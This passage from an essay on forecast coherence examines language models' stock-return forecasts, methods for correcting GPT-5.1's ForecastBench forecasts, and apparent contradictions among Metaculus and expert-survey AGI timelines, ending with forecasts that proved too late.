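For language models, the link between coherence and accuracy looks stronger. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 cases, each one stock on one day between August and December 2025. They gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers. Across this test and many variations on it, they collected 365,100 forecasts.

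In one especially incoherent case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two combined. Across the 15 models, the average Dutch-book profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings.

This correlation is of limited use for improving forecasts. The models' average Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so replacing the least accurate model with the most accurate one would improve the score by only about 9%. Some of the models were also trained on data from after the test period, which Andrews and Sarkar warn could have influenced the models' accuracy. A model that had memorized the outcomes would also be perfectly coherent, so it would strengthen the correlation without having any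 skill at forecasting.

Coherence also depends heavily on how the questions are asked. GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it received all 14 questions about a stock at once. It became less coherent when the prompt included an irrelevant remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. One of the largest increases in incoherence came from a remark that the user, who knew little about forecasting, had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Random variation explains little of this model's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical across five repetitions. Averaging repeated answers therefore helped only modestly.

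Asking all the questions together is an easy way to get coherent forecasts from this model. But if the students' results carry over to models, it would also make coherence a weaker sign of which models know more, because a model could make its numbers consistent without having better information.

### Correcting a language model's forecasts

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correction makes a language model's forecasts more accurate. They used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, with access to web search. The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes new yes-or-no questions about future events. The test set had 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from data sources such as economic databases, all published between May and July 2026.

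For each question, another language model wrote several related ones, such as its negation or easier and harder versions of the same event. GPT-5.1 forecast all of them separately. Yuan and colleagues then compared CAP, which they call projection, with several other ways of revising the forecasts. One used a smaller language model that they had trained on earlier ForecastBench questions. This model read the whole group of questions, along with GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning, and gave new probabilities.

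| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of implication constraints |
|---|---|---|
| CAP | −2.79% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make its forecasts consistent | +3.98% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.57% | −53% |
| Trained model | −9.32% | −83% |
| Trained model, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.67% | −79% |
| Trained model, with ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions | −8.88% | −50% |

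GPT-5.1 made its forecasts less accurate when it reconciled them itself, even though it removed every violation. The trained model did best, mostly because it could read the reasoning behind the forecasts. Without the reasoning, it improved the score by about as much as CAP.

Making related forecasts agree seems to have contributed little to the trained model's accuracy. The model was almost as accurate when it was given ten separate forecasts of the same question and no related questions, and the difference was not statistically significant. With related questions, the model's accuracy advantage over the plain average of ten forecasts was not significant either, but it had a clearer advantage over both alternatives in consistency.

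Yuan and colleagues argue that CAP can make a good forecast worse. In their example, which uses the same numbers as the earlier AI one, a forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 probability of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 probability of winning by at least 5%, so CAP sets both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. But if the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, CAP makes the first forecast worse, because it was already correct.

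Correction can make one forecast worse without contradicting the accuracy theorem, which covers only the total squared error. In the second case, the squared errors are 0 and 0.04 before correction and 0.0025 and 0.0225 after it. The first forecast gets worse, but the second improves by more, so the total falls from 0.04 to 0.025. The total would also fall for any other coherent pair of true probabilities.

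The distinction matters for the ForecastBench result because Yuan and colleagues scored only the original questions. Each group contained about seven questions on average, and CAP could have improved the forecasts for the added ones while making those for the originals worse. This was a plausible risk because GPT-5.1's forecasts were less accurate for the negated questions (a Brier score of 0.176) than for the originals (0.152), although both concerned the same events. The theorem therefore did not guarantee the improvement of 2.79%, which is a small empirical finding.

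### Questions that nobody can score yet

All these tests of accuracy used questions that had known answers or would have them within months. Andrews and Sarkar measured coherence over much longer periods by asking about a stock's return on a single day 2, 5 or 10 years ahead. The average Dutch-book profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, three to four times the average for forecasts of the next day's return. Nobody can yet tell whether the more coherent long-range forecasts are also more accurate.

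The moon-landing results may not apply to such questions either. Weighting worked there because some students knew the answer, and their knowledge made them coherent. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about the distant future, so a coherent forecaster may only have noticed how the questions are connected.

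## Contradictory AI timeline questions and expert surveys

Before correcting a set of AI timeline forecasts, one has to decide which milestones imply which others. For the two Metaculus questions on general AI, passing the strong question's tests doesn't necessarily imply passing the weak question's tests. The strong tests are harder, but they don't include all the weak ones, according to the criteria Chris Leong quotes in *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*

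| | Weak AGI question | Strong AGI question |
|---|---|---|
| Passing for human in conversation (a Turing test) | At the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | For two hours, with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of language understanding, and a 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 75% on every subject in a broad question set, and 90% on average |
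| Programming | No test | 90% of interview-level problems right on the first attempt |
| Other | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions |

Strong AGI doesn't strictly imply weak AGI, because a system could pass every test for strong AGI without ever playing Montezuma's Revenge, or after training on dozens of SAT exams. A company with a strong system could probably teach it the game, but someone would have to bother to do so and announce the result.

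If Metaculus showed a later median date for weak AGI than for strong AGI, the forecasts would look absurd but would not violate any axiom of probability. There seems to be no record of this happening. The median date for weak AGI was almost five years earlier than the one for strong AGI when Leong compared the questions, and about three years earlier in 2026.

If one assumes the implication anyway, the correction is to average the two cumulative forecasts wherever the strong one is higher. The following forecasts are invented:

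| | By 2028 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI, stated | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Strong AGI, stated | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Weak AGI, corrected | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Strong AGI, corrected | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The stated forecasts put the median date for strong AGI at 2030 and for weak AGI some time later. The correction moves both medians to the same date, shortly after 2030. Each date can be corrected separately because the corrected probabilities never fall as the date gets later. The corrected probability for weak AGI is the higher of its stated probability and the average of the two stated probabilities, and the one for strong AGI is the lower of its stated probability and that average. Since the stated probabilities and their average never fall over time, the corrected probabilities don't either.

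A more cautious correction would allow for the Montezuma's Revenge requirement. Suppose the forecaster assigns a 0.04 probability to strong AGI arriving by 2030 without weak AGI. The strong forecast may then exceed the weak one by 0.04, so only 0.06 of the 0.10 gap is a violation, and CAP gives 0.47 for strong AGI and 0.43 for weak AGI instead of 0.45 for both.

### Why the median dates don't add up

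The forecast time between milestones puzzled Leong. Metaculus then had median dates of 14 April 2026 for weak AGI and 26 January 2031 for strong AGI, 57 months apart. But a separate question, on the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI, had a median of only 25.82 months. Adding that to the weak AGI date puts superintelligence in June 2028, more than two and a half years before strong AGI.

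A Metaculus listing from sometime between May and October 2026 has the same pattern. The forecasts give a 25% chance of a value below the lower quartile and a 25% chance of a value above the upper quartile.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 | about 1,800 |
| Strong AGI | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 | about 1,900 |
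| Months from weak AGI to superintelligence | 8.45 | 28.1 | 117 | 357 |

Adding the medians puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before strong AGI. But medians can't be added in this way, as someone pointed out in reply to Leong. Consider a single coherent forecaster who sees three equally likely scenarios:

| Scenario | Weak AGI | Years until strong AGI | Strong AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
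| Early start, long wait | 2027 | 10 | 2037 |
| Early start, short wait | 2028 | 1 | 2029 |
| Late start, short wait | 2035 | 1 | 2036 |
| Median | 2028 | 1 | 2036 |

Adding the median wait to the median start date gives 2029, seven years before the median date for strong AGI. A late start and a long wait each have a probability of only one in three, but either one delays strong AGI, so a late arrival is more likely than not.

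Means can be added. In this example, 2030 plus 4 years gives 2034. But means are of little use for open-ended timelines. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) put 1.5% of their probability after the year 2200, and the mean would depend heavily on how far after 2200 that probability lies.

The 2026 forecasts are in fact compatible with one another. Suppose that superintelligence implies strong AGI and that strong AGI implies weak AGI. Four equally likely scenarios can then match all nine published numbers:

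| Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Superintelligence | Months from weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | January 2027 | February 2027 | 6 |
| June 2027 | December 2028 | June 2029 | 24 |
| January 2028 | January 2032 | January 2034 | 72 |
| January 2032 | January 2038 | January 2044 | 144 |

Each of the three forecasts has one scenario below its lower quartile, one between the lower quartile and the median, one between the median and the upper quartile, and one above the upper quartile. In this distribution, an early weak AGI would lead to superintelligence quickly and a late one slowly, which isn't a strange assumption. CAP would leave these forecasts unchanged.

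The forecasts would contradict each other only if their numbers were more extreme. If strong AGI arrives after 26 March 2028, so does superintelligence. In that case, either weak AGI arrives after 3 September 2027 or superintelligence follows weak AGI by more than the 6.8 months between those dates. The probabilities of these two events must therefore add up to at least 0.75, the probability that strong AGI arrives after 26 March 2028. The first event has a probability of 0.5. If forecasters gave only a 10% chance to a wait of more than six months, the sum would be at most 0.6, and no probability distribution would fit all the forecasts.

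Leong compared only medians, which can never produce such a contradiction on their own as long as weak AGI has the earlier median date. A forecaster can always assign half the probability to an early weak AGI followed by a long wait, and the other half to a later weak AGI followed by a short wait.

The forecasts could still reflect confused or outdated views. Leong could not tell which definition of weak AGI the question about months used. Far fewer people answered that question than the other two, and they may disagree with the people who answered those. People who replied to Leong also suggested that forecasters forget to update their forecasts. Outdated forecasts could matter a great deal because the dates move quickly. A copy of the strong question that the Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 has a median of September 2032, almost two years later than the listing above.

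### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

Surveys of AI researchers contain a much larger apparent contradiction. In October 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report forecasts for two similar milestones:

- **High-level machine intelligence**, when machines working without human help could do every task better than people and at a lower cost.
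- **Full automation of labor**, when machines could do the same for every occupation.

Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The average of the researchers' cumulative forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks (1,714 respondents) and in 2116 for all occupations (774 respondents). The median researcher's dates may differ. The gap between the two 50% dates was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

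If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. All tasks should then be no more likely than all occupations by any given date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the average answers of the researchers who had to give probabilities for fixed periods:

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|
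| All tasks | 18.3% | 34.7% | 54.6% (40 years) |
| All occupations | 6.0% | 12.3% | 24.7% (50 years) |

The violation at 20 years is 22.4 percentage points and doesn't depend on curve-fitting. It doesn't mean that any one researcher was inconsistent, because AI Impacts asked some of them about tasks and others about occupations. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so each group is an unbiased sample of all the respondents, and the gap probably comes from the questions themselves. On Metaculus, people choose which questions to answer, so a gap could come from differences between the groups of forecasters.

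Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. One difference is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This could make the two answers compatible, but only for someone very pessimistic. A forecaster might give all tasks a 34.7% probability within 20 years if there is no disruption, and all occupations 12.3% overall. If all tasks imply all occupations, the chance of no disruption can be at most 0.123 / 0.347, or about 35%, so the forecaster would have to think a major disruption to science within 20 years is at least 65% likely.

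The order of the questions may matter more. Before being asked about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking of a hard case could easily make full automation seem further away. In the 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have forecast adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions.

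### Whether to correct the survey

CAP can treat the two groups as one panel in which each judge skipped one question. Weighting the two questions equally sets both 20-year forecasts to 23.5%, while weighting all respondents equally sets them to about 28%, because more than twice as many people answered the question about tasks. The group sizes differ only because of how AI Impacts divided its sample, so weighting the questions equally seems more sensible.

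The argument for correcting the two averages is that the accuracy theorem applies however the contradiction arose, as long as the implication holds. With equal weights, the correction would improve their total Brier score by at least 0.025, five times the minimum in the earlier 0.50/0.40 example.

Adamczewski argues for a single estimate because, in practice, publishing two has meant that readers see the earlier one. Of the 20 papers he checked that cite the preprint, seven reported either result. Six of those gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both. His own combined estimate gives both sets of answers equal weight and has a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

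He also points out that Grace and colleagues already combine answers to differently worded questions. Researchers asked to name years put a 50% chance of AI being able to do all tasks 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers, so any objection in principle to combining wordings also applies to that date.

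The argument against correcting the forecasts is that the gap between them is one of the survey's most informative results. A small change of wording moved the forecast by about 70 years, which suggests that many researchers have no settled view of when full automation will be feasible. A corrected figure of 23.5% hides this. Researchers might also not give this figure if they saw both questions. Some might raise their forecast for occupations to match their forecast for tasks, while others might decide they had been too optimistic about tasks.

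It seems best to publish the two original forecasts first, along with the framing effect, and then offer a corrected number for people who need one. AI Impacts has kept its different question wordings from survey to survey because they show how much the wording affects the answers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces its latest published survey, from 2024.

### A third definition of AGI

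Forecasts from different surveys are even harder to correct together. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI experts and successful forecasters about the future of AI. In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, AGI meant a commercially available system that does two things:

- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
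- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. A forecaster with exactly these views gives AGI a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050, and reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. Quoting 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not would therefore be wrong, though it is an easy mistake to make.

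This looks like another contradiction. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply than human workers would presumably meet both of the panel's conditions. Yet the chance of such machines by 2047 was 50% in the 2023 survey, while the panel's numbers imply only a 40% chance of AGI, as the panel defines it, by 2050.

In this case there is probably no logical implication to enforce. The survey asked when the machines would be feasible, while the panel's question requires a commercial product and the agreement of most of the panel's members. Different people answered the two questions, two and a half years apart. Averaging the two forecasts would mix a real disagreement with a difference in definitions, and the result would not clearly describe either milestone.

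### Pooled timelines are not coherentized ones

Nobody seems to have published a coherentized AI timeline, though Adamczewski comes closest. If the two survey questions are treated as being about the same event, averaging their probabilities with equal weight gives the same result as CAP. But Adamczewski took medians, and he was trying to produce a single headline estimate, not to correct a violation of the laws of probability.

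Another published combination, by the research organisation Epoch AI, pools five judgment-based forecasts, weighted by how much its staff trusted each one. The medians included 2039 from Metaculus, as of October 2022, and 2043 from the forecasting team Samotsvety. The combined median was 2045. Epoch AI warned that the forecasts define AGI differently, but pooling them required treating them as forecasts of the same event.

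Coherentization would keep the events separate and use the logical relations between them. Pooling forecasts into a single timeline removes contradictions only because there is no longer a second timeline to compare it with. For example, Epoch AI took only the forecast for all tasks (median 2059) from the 2022 AI Impacts survey and left out the forecast for all occupations (median 2164).

### Coherent forecasts that are all too late

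Correction also doesn't remove errors that all the forecasts share. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were the main group that overestimated it.

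Todd's own forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. These forecasts were consistent with each other, since the predicted score rises over time, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026, close to his 2030 forecast more than three years early.

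His review is limited as evidence about AGI dates because it covers a short period and relies heavily on benchmarks, mathematics and company revenue. Forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment by now were right. The review is still a reason to suspect that long-range dates are too late, and some forecasters have recently moved theirs earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. In August, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

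Mathematics has the clearest example of coherent forecasts that were badly wrong. The 2023 survey put AI proofs publishable in top journals 22 years away, and solutions to long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems 27 years away. This order is coherent because solving a Millennium problem also means proving a publishable theorem. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, so both forecasts were about two decades too late.

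CAP could not have helped much even if these forecasts had been incoherent. Averaging two forecasts leaves their sum the same, so forecasts that are too low on average stay just as low on average. Suppose someone in 2023 had assigned a probability of 0.05 to publishable proofs by the end of 2026 and 0.07 to a Millennium solution by then. CAP would have changed both to 0.06. Both events happened with the Navier–Stokes proof, so CAP would have improved the total Brier score only from 1.7674 to 1.7672.
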